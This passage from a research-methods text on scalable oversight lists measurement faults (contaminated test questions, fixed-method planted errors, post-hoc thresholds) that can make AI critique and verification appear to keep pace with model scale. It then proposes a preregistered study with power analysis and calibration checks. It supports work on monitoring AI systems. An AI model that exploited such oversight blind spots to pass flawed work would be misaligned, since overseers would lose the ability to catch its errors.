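| Fault | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Plain accuracy on an uneven mix of answers | A verifier that accepts everything seems to improve as the writer does |
| Errors planted by a fixed method | Makes oversight seem to keep pace, because the errors don't become subtler as models grow |
| Test questions that appeared in training | Raises G and D, and probably the CD gap, since a remembered answer supports a verdict without locating the mistake |
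| Tests that reject correct programs | Lowers D as writers improve |
| More computation for judging than for writing | Raises the GD gap |
| Choosing each model's threshold after seeing the results | Raises the GV gap, most of all where data are scarce |

*Hard2Verify* avoids two of these faults. It uses errors that models made naturally, and 78.5% of its solutions are to open-ended problems, where remembering a final answer helps little.

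### A design for a trustworthy measurement

To avoid most of these problems, a study could use two model families with eight sizes each, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of pretraining compute. All models within a family would have the same pretraining data and the same later training, which would include equal numbers of example critiques and verdicts.

The tasks could be programs, short proofs and summaries, with questions written after the models' training cutoffs. The questions should range widely in difficulty, so that no model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Each model would write two answers per question, then judge and criticize them. Every model would also judge one shared set of answers, which would show whether a change in the gap came from better judgement or from subtler errors.

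Two experts would establish the ground truth independently, with far more time than the raters who check critiques. If a discriminator or critic flagged an answer that both experts had passed, a third expert would review it without knowing which model or method had flagged it. The third expert would also review a random sample of answers that neither the experts nor any discriminator or critic had flagged, to look for flaws they had all missed.

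The discriminator would get as much reasoning text as the critic uses. For questions with a final answer, the generator's baseline would include a majority vote with the same total computation. The researchers would report C both with a person checking the critiques and with the model's own estimate of their validity and severity. The difference would show how much the person contributes.

About 1,500 questions per task would be a reasonable size. With that many, if D and C select different answers on 30% of questions and raters are right 85% of the time, fitting a straight line to one family's eight CD gaps would give 80% power to detect a 3-point change between the smallest and largest models. If individual models also scatter around the line by about 1 point, the power falls to roughly 50%, but averaging the slopes of both families restores it to about 80%. The 16 models would need 48,000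 critique checks per task, close to the 47,000 judgements of critiques that Saunders and colleagues collected for training and testing.

Before collecting results, the researchers would publish the prompts, the thresholds and one main test, of the slope of the CD gap against the logarithm of compute. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a suitable statistical model, which compares several language models on the same questions and accounts for questions that share a passage. Testing three tasks gives three chances of a false alarm. Holm's procedure, which the software library *evalci* (2026) includes, controls for this by requiring the strongest result to pass at 5%/3, the next at 5%/2 and the last at 5%.

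The plan should also define a flat trend, because a result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the study was too small. The researchers could call the CD gap flat if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change lay between −3 and +3 points, and call the result inconclusive if the interval included both zero and values outside that range. Showing that a gap is flat in this sense takes about a third more data than detecting a 3-point change.

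This study could also use two checks from a method by Kaplan that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes and adapts. One compares two sets of samples from the same model, where any apparent change in the gap must be noise. The other introduces a known effect. For example, the researchers could replace a fifth of a critic's valid critiques with empty ones and confirm that the measured CD gap rises.
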